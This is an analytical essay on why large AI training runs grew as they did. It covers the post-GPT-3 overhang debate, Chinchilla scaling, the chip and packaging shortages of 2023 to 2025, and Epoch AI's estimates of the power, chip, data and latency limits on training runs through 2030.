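In April 2021 Jones returned to his forecast in the comments on *Are we in an AI overhang?*. He called the post "shrill" and wrote that events had fallen substantially short of his fears. He still believed that companies could run vastly larger projects and that the overhang was several orders of magnitude, but he had underestimated how hard it would be to convince the people who controlled the budgets. GPT-3 had changed his mind so much that he dropped everything to work on AI safety. He had assumed that his reaction was fairly typical, but he now knew of nobody else who had done the same.

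He still thought that within 18 months there was a substantial chance somebody would reveal a model ten times larger, but that a hundredfold increase was very unlikely. Counting from April 2021, he was nearly right about the tenfold model, since PaLM appeared a year later with eight times GPT-3's compute.

### Why nobody moved faster

In 2021, Branwen still blamed disbelief in scaling. He argued that GPT-3 had used up only one small overhang, the hardware that an ordinary corporate research budget could buy. Going much further would take far more money, though still little by the standards of other industries. He suggested a tenth of the cost of one failed drug. He thought nobody at the relevant companies believed in scaling enough to pay for it, and that OpenAI was relying on its past success while it turned into a software business.

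Gopher counts against the strongest version of this claim, because DeepMind began training it so soon after GPT-3. But its size suggests that DeepMind was testing scale cautiously rather than betting on it. A year later, Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that most researchers still had no interest in scaling and that many were hostile to it. He expected $10 million training runs to become increasingly ordinary over the next two years, a modest forecast for one of scaling's keenest advocates.

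OpenAI believed in scaling but still took nearly three years, so disbelief cannot explain its delay. Some of that time probably went into engineering. Like GPT-3, Gopher was too large for one chip's memory, so Rae and colleagues had to split it across many. The chips spent only about half their time on the model's main multiplications. They spent another 17% repeating calculations to save memory and 16% on overhead from splitting the model.

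Megatron-Turing, with 530 billion parameters, was even harder to fit. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes the hardware and software Microsoft and Nvidia used to train it. Each copy of the model occupied 280 GPUs, with its layers spread over 35 servers and each layer split among the eight GPUs in a server.

A hundredfold run also needed a much larger cluster than anyone is known to have used by then. Training Gopher took 920 hours on 4,096 chips. At the same speed, a run with a hundred times GPT-3's compute would have taken those chips more than five years, and finishing in 90 days would have required about 95,000 of them. Waiting for faster chips was therefore sensible, but they were hard to get. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* describes a GPU shortage so persistent that many users never got an A100 and five-year-old V100s were still in heavy use.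 Branwen expected the chips that Google, Facebook and others had ordered in large numbers to come into use only over the following two years.

The best way to use the extra compute was also unclear until March 2022, when *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) showed that developers had been training their models on too little text. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of data to find the combination that gave the lowest loss for each compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and increase the training text 1.8 times. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

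*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* traced part of its disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which sets how much each batch of text changes the model. Developers lower this rate as training proceeds, and Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length, and skewed the results towards large models.

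To test the new recipe, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It also beat Megatron-Turing, which was much larger and had used about 1.5 times as much compute, on most of the tests they shared. The main comparison included only two large models, but the difference between them was clear.

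The new recipe changed what a hundredfold run would involve:

| Run with 100 times GPT-3's compute | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's recipe | 5 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Hoffmann's recipe | 0.5 trillion | 10.5 trillion |

The new recipe called for a model about the size of Megatron-Turing, while the old one would have required a model almost ten times that size. The smaller model was easier to engineer and cheaper to run, but finding enough text to train it was harder, since 10.5 trillion tokens is more than four times the entire collection from which DeepMind had drawn Gopher's training data.

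The 2022 result came too late to explain why anyone held back in 2020. But the mistake it corrected had made extra compute look less useful than it was. A company that had rushed into a hundredfold run would also have wasted much of its money, so Jones's critics had a stronger case on this point than they knew.

The remaining explanation is that no product had yet justified the expense. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for narrower products it could sell, such as Codex, which writes computer code. Branwen expected the largest companies to keep their models from the public for fear of embarrassment. He later called this his most important wrong prediction, because he had not foreseen the "Sputnik moment" of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to his notes in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*,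 Google responded by merging its two AI groups and ordering DeepMind to concentrate on a competitor, Gemini. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the first model in Epoch AI's table trained with more than a hundred times GPT-3's compute, appeared about a year after ChatGPT.

That sequence suggests that Google had lacked a commercial reason more than the means, but the same explanation does not fit OpenAI. A 90-day run had to begin by mid-December 2022 to be ready for GPT-4's release in March. OpenAI must have arranged for the chips well before then, so it had committed to GPT-4 before it could know how popular ChatGPT would be. Money, engineering and the wait for A100s probably delayed OpenAI more than a lack of conviction did, while the reverse was probably true of Google.

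### The opposite worry

While Jones worried about a sudden jump, others thought growth would soon end. Lohn and Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extended OpenAI's trend, in which training compute doubled every 3.4 months. On that trend, a training run at the end of 2021 would use just over a million petaflop/s-days, or about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and cost more than $450 million at Google's cloud prices. In May 2023 the cost would pass the $13 billion spent on finding the Higgs boson, and in June 2026 it would pass American GDP. Even if a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, the cost would pass GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027.

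The chips would run out at about the same time. Lohn and Musser calculated that by the end of 2025 a single model on the trend would need every GPU in every data centre for three years. They assumed that data centres received 35 million AI chips a year, 28 million of them from Nvidia, and admitted that this was probably too high. It was much too high, since 28 million chips at $10,000 each would cost $280 billion a year, and Nvidia's data-centre sales in the summer quarter of 2020 were $1.75 billion, a fortieth of that rate. But the trend doubles so quickly that even a fortyfold error moves the date by only 18 months.

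They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already. It had already broken by the time of GPT-3, which was trained with less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for its release date. The first run in Epoch AI's table to exceed a million petaflop/s-days was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, three years later than the trend predicted.

Lohn and Musser's advice fared worse. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on larger runs, and urged governments to emphasise training researchers over buying computing power. But growth in training compute slowed without stopping. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) estimated it at about fourfold a year, and counted two models above 10²³ FLOP released in 2020, 21 in 2022 and 42 in 2023. Five years of fourfold growth gives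 an increase of about a thousand times, compared with more than a hundred thousand times at the old rate, so the limits were much further off. Even so, a later CSET paper, *Summary of Scaling AI*, suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing.

Lohn and Musser's estimate for a single large project was much better. They imagined a "GPT-4" with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3, and calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, $200 million and 7,600 GPUs running for a year. The real GPT-4 took about 243,000 petaflop/s-days, equivalent to roughly 6,000 GPUs for a year. Their compute estimate was therefore within about a factor of two, although their paper argued that such growth could not last. They also noted that even a $2 billion run would need only a tiny share of the world's chips. They thought the main obstacle was probably moving data among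 so many processors, which OpenAI evidently overcame.

### A $40 million run and a trillion-dollar company

In April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, a contributor to an online discussion of compute overhangs estimated that the compute for a leading language model's final training run cost about $40 million. The big technology companies were worth about $1 trillion each, or 25,000 times as much. The contributor concluded that labs could still use much more compute if they chose to.

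The comparison does show that money was not yet the limit for the richest companies. Market value is a poor measure of what a company can spend, but $40 million was also only 0.1% of the $40 billion annual budget that Jones had attributed to each technology giant in 2020. At the same price per unit of compute, a run 25 times larger would have cost $1 billion, or 2.5% of that budget.

But that price was low. For a run of GPT-4's size, $40 million is about 82 cents per A100-hour. At the $2.94 that Lohn and Musser found on Google's price list, the run would have cost $143 million. Rent is also only a small part of the commitment, because somebody has to buy the machines and keep them busy after the run ends. Another analysis from 2023 put the rent for GPT-4's final run at about $60 million and the cost of the hardware at about $500 million. Buying 25 times as much hardware would have cost $12.5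 billion, nearly a third of a technology giant's $40 billion.

The estimate also did not show that anyone could have supplied the chips. A run 25 times the size of GPT-4, using the same chips for the same length of time, would have needed about 625,000 A100s in one cluster. A participant in the same discussion suspected that a lab could not simply decide to spend $1 billion on compute, but admitted they did not fully understand why.

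## The accelerator shortages of 2023 to 2025 as evidence

A lab that decided in 2023 to spend $1 billion on computing would have had to wait for the hardware. In March of that year, Nvidia (2023) announced that Oracle's cloud was offering the new H100 in limited numbers and that Amazon's would follow. By August, Microsoft's and Google's clouds had effectively run out for customers who wanted hundreds or thousands of H100s, according to *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Pascal, 2023), which draws on conversations with cloud executives and AI founders. Pascal estimated that a start-up ordering 5,000 H100s would wait four or five months for the first 2,000 to 4,000, and about six months for the rest. Companies buying their own H100 servers commonly waited 36 to 52 weeks, according to *NVIDIA AI GPU Customers Reportedly Selling Off Excess Hardware* (T0@st, TechPowerUp).

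The leading labs were short of GPUs too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had so few that it would be glad if people used its products less. An anonymous source told Pascal that Microsoft was rationing GPUs among its employees, probably because OpenAI was taking so many.

Pascal guessed that buyers wanted about 432,000 H100s, worth $15 billion at $35,000 each, when Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre sales were $4.28 billion. The guess is generous because it includes 100,000 chips for Meta, although Pascal also gives a figure of 25,000, and counts some chips twice, once for the lab that wants them and once for the cloud company that would buy them on its behalf. The total falls to 245,000 if Meta wanted only 25,000 and OpenAI and the other AI start-ups would have rented all 112,000 of theirs from cloud companies. Those 245,000 chips would still have cost $8.6 billion,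 twice Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales.

### Why packaging ran short first

An H100 could hardly get data from its memory fast enough without packaging like TSMC's CoWoS, according to HotHardware's *TSMC Candidly Explains Why It Can't Keep Up*. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023) that the company had no trouble making the processors but could not package as many as customers wanted. In September its chairman, Mark Liu, said TSMC was meeting about 80% of customers' needs, according to T0@st's *TSMC Prediction*. TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023) reported that Liu blamed a sudden threefold increase in demand for CoWoS and expected the shortage to last until early 2025.

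The same rise in orders affected the two parts of TSMC's business very differently. AI processors brought in about 6% of its revenue, so tripling those orders would have added about 12% to the total. TSMC had room for that because demand for other chips was weak, and it expected its revenue to fall by about 10% in 2023. CoWoS was a small operation that mainly served AI and other high-performance chips, so when those orders tripled, most of its workload tripled too.

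Packaging lines are quicker to expand than chip factories. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and reached high-volume production there at the end of 2024. In 2023, TSMC planned to raise its CoWoS packaging capacity from 8,000 wafers (discs that each hold many chips) a month to about 20,000 by the end of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity*. TSMC does not publish its actual capacity, but the industry estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology* suggest that it reached nearly twice the planned figure. The table combines these industry estimates with Morgan Stanley's estimates of how many wafers each customer received, which appear in Alderson's blog post *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*. The customer figures for 2025 are forecasts.

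| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS capacity at year-end, wafers a month | 13,000–16,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 65,000–75,000 |
| Wafers over the whole year | 117,000 | 370,000 | 670,000 |
| Nvidia's share | 45% | 54% | 63% |
| Broadcom's share | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| AMD's share | 6% | 11% | 7% |

At the midpoints of these ranges, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. Nvidia took about two thirds of the additional wafers. Broadcom's share fell, but the number of wafers it received almost quadrupled, so Google's supply of TPUs was also growing quickly. TSMC also had to change what it built, because Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, needed CoWoS-L, a newer version of the process. DIGITIMES expected Nvidia's demand for CoWoS-L to rise from 32,000 wafers in 2024 to 380,000 in 2025. It also expected two other packaging companies, ASE and Amkor, to reach a combined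 17,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, about a quarter of TSMC's capacity.

High-bandwidth memory was scarce too. In May 2024, the chief executive of SK Hynix, the largest supplier, said that its 2024 output and almost all of its 2025 output had sold out, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix’s HBM chip orders fully booked; 12-layer HBM3E in Q3*. KED Global's *SK Hynix aims to lock in all 2026 HBM orders by mid-2025* reported that by March 2025 the company was aiming to settle all its 2026 orders by the end of June.

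These announcements are weaker evidence of scarcity than they seem. SK Hynix said it wanted early agreements to stabilize its revenue, and a company that sells each year's output in advance will be sold out even in a fairly balanced market. Supply was also growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide HBM sales rose from $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, although some of the increase may reflect higher prices.

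### The queue shortens in 2024

The wait for an H100 had fallen to three or four months by February 2024, according to TechPowerUp, about a year before Liu expected the packaging shortage to end. Some companies had unused H100s. Others resold theirs or reduced their orders, partly because cloud companies had made it easier to rent chips for short periods, according to Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them*.

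Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* put the company's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity at $16.1 billion in January 2024, down from the previous quarter because some suppliers were delivering faster.

Rental prices also fell. In 2023 some cloud companies charged as much as $8 an hour for an H100, but by late 2024 many smaller ones charged $2 to $3. Amazon, which had been more expensive, cut its H100 prices by about 44% in June 2025. The price rises that CNAS described came in 2026.

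Even so, TSMC was still short of packaging capacity. In July 2024 Wei said that supply would be tight through 2025 and that he hoped it would match demand in 2025 or 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Spare H100s and a packaging shortage could coexist because the largest buyers were moving to Blackwell, which also needed CoWoS. These buyers also needed large clusters on a single site, which nobody could assemble from spare H100s scattered among small cloud companies. Tom's Hardware noted that companies training their own language models, such as OpenAI, were still short of GPUs while other buyers were reselling theirs.

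### Chips without buildings

Nvidia's sales more than doubled in each of the next two financial years, then grew by about two thirds. The figures for supply obligations come from Nvidia's accounts and, for January 2025, from a summary of its annual report by Game Industry Library.

| Financial year ending in January | Nvidia's revenue | Growth | Supply obligations at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | 126% | $16.1 billion |
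| 2025 | $130.5 billion | 114% | $30.8 billion |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | 65% | |

Supply was tight again by the autumn of 2025. In October, Wei said TSMC was very short of capacity for making processors as well as packaging them (TSMC, 2025). A month later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the company's results that cloud GPUs had sold out. Nvidia's supply commitments had risen by 63% in one quarter, according to Climateer Investing (2025), a blog that reproduced notes on the company's earnings call.

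Those commitments show what Nvidia expected to sell, not what its customers could use. Its stock of components and unsold chips also rose by 32% that quarter, faster than its revenue. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably to sell in China once the American government allowed it. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has more memory. Nvidia therefore had enough chips in storage for seven clusters of 100,000 while customers elsewhere were complaining of a shortage.

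Microsoft also complained of shortages, but its explanation changed. In July 2024 it told investors that demand for its AI services exceeded its capacity. That December its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company was short of power but no longer short of chips. In January 2025 its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that it lacked power and space. In late 2025 Nadella said Microsoft had chips in storage that it could not plug in because it did not have enough finished buildings with electricity.

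Wei heard the opposite from cloud companies. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said that when he asked them about electricity, they told him they had begun planning their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. Cloud companies have an obvious motive to tell TSMC this, since they want it to build more factories. Nadella's remark deserves more weight because it was an embarrassing admission to shareholders that Microsoft had bought expensive equipment it could not use.

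Different companies could also face different limits. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call lists power, finance, memory and chip manufacturing as constraints. A company in Microsoft's position could not have used more chips from TSMC for a larger training run until it had somewhere to put them.

### From a shortage to a limit on training

Even if labs could not get all the chips they wanted, several features of the shortage weaken the case that supply limited their largest runs.

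One is Nvidia's pricing. An H100 originally sold for around $33,000, but second-hand ones sold for $40,000 to $51,000 on eBay, according to *GPU Shortage Intensifies*. When a seller charges less than buyers would pay, a queue forms and the seller decides who goes first. Pascal reported that Nvidia favoured well-known companies, promising start-ups and customers who committed more money up front, and suspected that it gave less to cloud companies developing rival chips. CoreWeave, a young cloud company in which Nvidia had invested, received more H100s than Google's cloud. If Nvidia had auctioned its chips, the richest labs could probably have bought more of them, leaving smaller companies without. Part of the limit on any one lab therefore came from how Nvidia allocated its chips.

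Charlie Boyle, who ran Nvidia's server business, denied that there was much of a shortage. He told VentureBeat that Nvidia was "building plenty" and that cloud companies had sold much of their capacity in advance. Boyle had an interest in reassuring customers, and Wei's account of packaging contradicts him. But he was probably right that long reservations made chips look scarcer than they were.

Hoarding also lengthened waiting times. A cloud executive told Pascal that scarcity had made GPUs look like a competitive advantage, so companies stockpiled them and made the scarcity worse. The resales of early 2024 show that some buyers had ordered more than they needed. But excess orders cannot have accounted for most of the demand. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 27% in the quarter to January 2024, as waiting times were falling, and the company forecast further growth. If most of the orders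 had been duplicates, its sales should have dropped once buyers felt safe cancelling them.

Much of the demand was for inference. In 2023 Altman said OpenAI was short of chips for both training and inference, but would rather have more for inference if it had to choose. A lab short of chips could still have put training first.

The hardest question is whether the shortage was a temporary backlog or a lasting limit on supply. The wait for H100s fits the first description well. Demand tripled suddenly, TSMC expanded its packaging lines, and most buyers could get the chip within about a year. But demand kept growing, so TSMC was still short of packaging capacity two years later, after increasing it almost fivefold. Manufacturing was limiting how fast the total number of chips could grow, though that limit was rising quickly.

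TSMC's caution was part of what limited supply. In July 2023 Liu said nobody could extrapolate the "short-term frenzy" over AI, and TSMC lowered its planned investment for the year towards the bottom of a range of $32 billion to $36 billion. On TSMC's earnings call in October 2025, a JPMorgan analyst pointed out that the company's revenue had grown by 50% since its previous peak in 2022, but its investment by only about 10%. By January 2026 TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year. Wei said he was "very nervous" about it. He had spent months asking cloud companies for evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and had also checked their finances and concluded that they were much richer than TSMC.

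In Branwen's account of 2020, Google could have paid for much larger models but did not believe in them. Three years later the labs believed in them, but TSMC, their main manufacturer, was unsure whether the demand would last. Customers might have persuaded TSMC to build sooner by paying for new capacity in advance, so more money could have increased production, though only after years of construction. Nvidia, at least, could have afforded to pay more, since its gross margin was 76% in early 2024, which means it sold its products for about four times what they cost to make.

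A rough calculation shows how much supply a single run needed. Take a run with ten times GPT-4's compute, lasting 90 days on H100s at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers:

(2.1 × 10²⁶) ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 67,500 chips

At Pascal's price of $35,000, they would cost about $2.4 billion.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Share needed for the run |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $4.3 billion | 55% |
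| January 2024 | $18.4 billion | 13% |
| January 2026 | $62.3 billion | 4% |

In early 2023, supply would have stopped most labs from attempting such a run, because one customer would have needed more than half of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter. Its share of the current chips would have been even higher, since those sales included networking equipment and older chips. Within nine months, a large customer could have bought the chips without taking an extraordinary share of Nvidia's output. It would still have needed a site that could power and connect them, which, according to Microsoft, was the harder part by the end of 2024.

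### Whether the shortage held back any run

The largest known training runs grew about as fast during the shortage as before it, which suggests that the shortage did not seriously limit frontier training. The compute of the largest known run grew about 22-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 3 in February 2025, or fivefold a year, compared with about 4.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Both rates depend on uncertain estimates for two models, so the small difference between them means little. Growth might have been faster still with unlimited chips.

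xAI, the developer of Grok 3, is a stronger example. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, during the H100 shortage, and it had no older chips to fall back on. It still carried out the largest known training run less than two years later. A newcomer with enough money and Musk's connections could evidently obtain chips ahead of other buyers.

Some established companies already had enough chips. T0@st reports that the largest buyers acquired up to 150,000 H100s each in 2023. Running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, that many chips would perform about 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, very close to the compute Epoch AI estimates for Grok 3. Meta was reportedly one of those buyers, but it trained Llama 3.1, its largest model of 2024, on about 16,000 H100s, about a ninth of the number it had bought. It had other uses for the rest and had not connected them all into one cluster, so it could not have started a run on 150,000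 chips immediately.

Smaller companies could get large clusters too. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection, told Pascal that the company would have 22,000 H100s working by December 2023. On the same assumptions, those chips could have completed a training run with more than three times GPT-4's compute by spring 2024. But Inflection was not a typical start-up, because Nvidia was one of its investors.

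There is little direct evidence that a lack of chips delayed or shrank a frontier training run. Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, said in 2023 that the shortage was limiting both product releases and model training in ways outsiders could not see, but he gave no example. Most of OpenAI's specific complaints were about products. In 2023 Altman said that a lack of GPUs was delaying longer context windows, image features and fine-tuning for customers. In February 2025 he said OpenAI had run out of GPUs and would have to release GPT-4.5, which had already finished training, to its most expensive subscription tier first.

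Altman came closer to describing a limit on development in October 2024, when a Reddit user asked why OpenAI's next major model was taking so long. He answered that the lab could not release as many things at once as it wanted and had to make hard decisions about dividing its computing power. His answer suggests that more chips would have let OpenAI pursue more projects, but it does not suggest that the lab had cancelled or reduced a particular run.

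The clearest reported case comes from China. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. American export controls had restricted its access to Nvidia's best products, so the obstacle was political as well as technical. The case is weak evidence of how large a training run an American lab could have carried out.

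There would probably be few documented delays even if shortages had often mattered. Labs rarely announce the size of a run in advance, and a team that expects 50,000 chips will plan a model for 50,000 chips and never design the larger one it might have preferred. Nobody outside the lab would then see a delay or a cut. The purchases of 2023 and the steady growth in the largest runs are therefore better evidence than the lack of documented delays. They suggest that the shortage slowed the spread of computing power across the industry more than it limited the largest training runs.

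## Estimates of the largest run that supply could support by 2030

The largest runs grew about fivefold a year despite the shortages of 2023 to 2025, but a run on 20 million chips would strain factories and power grids far more than one on 100,000. Epoch AI's August 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* started from Llama 3.1, which Meta had trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and took fourfold annual growth as the trend. Six years of growth at that rate would bring the largest run to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten thousand times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 used about ten thousand times as much compute as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

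The study calculated the largest run that each of four things would allow: electricity, chips, training data and latency (the unavoidable delay as signals pass between chips). It assumed that a run would last two to nine months and that one developer could gather 10% to 40% of the supply of power or chips. Most of the inputs are uncertain, so each ceiling is a range with an 80% chance of containing the true value.

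### Power and chips

An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 with its share of servers, networking and cooling. Llama 3.1's 16,000 H100s therefore needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but the study expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double the work done per watt, and runs to last three times as long:

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

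All American data centres together drew about 20 GW on average in 2024, mostly for purposes other than AI. The study thought a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW by 2030, judging by plans such as Stargate, a site that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly considering. A company could get more by linking several campuses. American data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW, which would reach 90 GW at 15% growth a year. Other uses would take 60 GW of that and leave 30 GW for AI. The best-equipped company might hold a third of the AI share and give 80% of its part to one run:

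30 GW × 0.33 × 0.8 ≈ 8 GW

Developers could also pay for new power plants. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, and the study estimated that by 2030 power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips it supplied. But transmission lines take about ten years, and new plants wait an average of five years to connect to the grid. Epoch AI therefore assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast.

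For chips, the same run lasting six months at 40% utilisation would need about 16 million H100-equivalents:

(2 × 10²⁹) ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 15.6 million seconds) ≈ 16 million

The study assumed that production of AI processors would grow by 30% to 100% a year, in line with plans to expand CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory production, and that new chips would get 44% faster each year. The 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of processors, so ordinary chip factories were not the obstacle. Once other labs' chips and those needed for inference were subtracted, the median projection left 100 million H100-equivalents for one run, enough to perform 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a little over four months.

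### Data and latency

Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe calls for about 20 tokens of text per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, the amount of data therefore sets the size of an efficient run:

training compute = 6 × tokens × (tokens ÷ 20) = 0.3 × tokens²

The study put the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a training run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens. The web might grow by half by 2030, which would still be slightly too little, but images and video could add the equivalent of another 400 trillion tokens. Nobody knows how much text an image can replace, and the study's estimates ranged from 2 tokens to 290. The study left out synthetic data, which is text that AI models write for training other models. Synthetic data might remove the limit, but producing it could take as much computing as the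 training itself.

Latency matters because part of the work has to happen in sequence. A developer divides the training text into batches and adjusts the model after each one. Many chips can work on a batch at once, but the next batch has to wait for the adjustment, and within a batch the data must pass through the model's layers in order:

minimum time = delay per layer × number of layers × number of batches

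With eight closely linked GPUs, the delay is at least 110 microseconds per layer for each batch. In the study's example of 300 million H100s, it rises to about 400 microseconds because signals must also travel between servers. Larger models have more layers and need more text, so beyond a certain size a run cannot finish within nine months.

| Limit | Available to one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
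|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1 × 10²⁸ – 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several campuses | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ – 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion – 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ – 1 × 10³² |

The lowest of the four ceilings determines the largest feasible run. Together, they gave an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with power likely to be the first limit and chip manufacturing the next. In the central power estimate, 8 GW would run about 19 million H100-equivalents if chips were four times as efficient as the H100, enough for 2.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in six months. The median ceiling for chips is about four times higher.

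If both central estimates are right, fourfold annual growth would almost exactly reach this ceiling by 2030, leaving a developer that stayed on the trend almost no slack. The study estimated that the chips for a run of that size would cost about $200 billion if it lasted three months, or about $100 billion if it lasted six.

The weakest step is the assumption that a company would give 80% of its chips to one run. Epoch AI reasoned that labs spend about equally on training and inference, and that training compute quadruples each year. Last year's training budget, now used for inference, would then be a quarter of this year's total. That leaves 75% for training, which Epoch AI put at about 80%. The calculation doesn't separately subtract compute for experiments, and it treats all training as one run.

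### How long a run can last

Running the same chips for longer is the cheapest way to enlarge a run, but it means forgoing newer ones. Epoch AI turned this trade-off into a model in 2022. A developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, and chips improve at a continuous rate g. The amount of computing each dollar buys is then proportional to:

run length × e^(g × start date)

Starting a day later loses a day of computing but makes the remaining days more productive. The two effects balance when the run lasts 1/g years. If hardware improves at a rate of 0.281 a year, the best length is 3.6 years. Better algorithms give a further reason to wait, so their rate of progress is added to g. Epoch AI later repeated the calculation with algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold:

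1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI left budget growth out of this estimate because it thinks engineers can add chips partway through a run. If a developer had to buy all its chips at the start, growing budgets would favour even shorter runs.

The length of the largest language-model runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, it would reach the limit in May 2027, with an uncertainty interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold (5 ÷ 1.4). A developer could make up the difference by adding chips faster, but would then reach the power limit sooner.

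Developers do not seem to have planned past runs this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* (2023) tested the 2022 model on 95 runs. The average run used a GPU model that was already 2.5 years old, so each dollar bought about half as much computing as it could have. Developers also did not get better value from their chips by choosing shorter runs. Researchers linked to EleutherAI, a group that develops open models, said that they did not time their runs around future hardware, which they found too hard to predict. New chips come out only every year or two, so a delay of a few months often brings no improvement. A company also keeps its chips after a run, so it doesn't have to recover their whole cost from one model.

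These are good reasons to reject the model as a description of how developers decide, but they matter less for its use as an upper limit, because impatience and competition also shorten runs. The longest of the 95 runs lasted six months, which exceeded only the 5.4-month limit set by the strictest version of the model, the one that included growing budgets. The sample also contained many small runs, whose developers had less to lose from using old chips. In a later white paper with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), Epoch AI expected growth in run length to slow gradually instead of stopping suddenly, because labs want to try new methods quickly. It expected runs to lengthen by 10% to 20% a year through 2030.

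### Why larger clusters take longer to arrive

The 2024 study estimated what would be possible in 2030 but did not assess whether investors would commit the money early enough. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that investors would probably hesitate. A thousandfold increase in computing could cost a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. Investors therefore have reason to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait for the resulting model to reach customers, and then decide whether to continue. The wait between planning a project and seeing the result also grows as the sums increase.

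| Step | A lab's investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million – $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

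Epoch AI summarised this as about one extra year of lead time for each tenfold increase in investment. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, and the total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion in around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI's best guess was about 2035. Adding one year for each tenfold increase would give about 2032, because $1 trillion is a little less than two tenfold increases from $15 billion. The 2035 date depends on delays accumulating as investment grows, and the size of each delay is uncertain. In the same article, Epoch AI mentions eight months per tenfold increase and calls four months plausible.

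The argument applies more directly to a lab's total compute than to its largest run. Epoch AI noted that training compute could keep growing fivefold annually for another year or two if labs gave training a larger share of their chips. Some projects also move much faster than the table suggests. xAI built the first phase of Colossus, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days.

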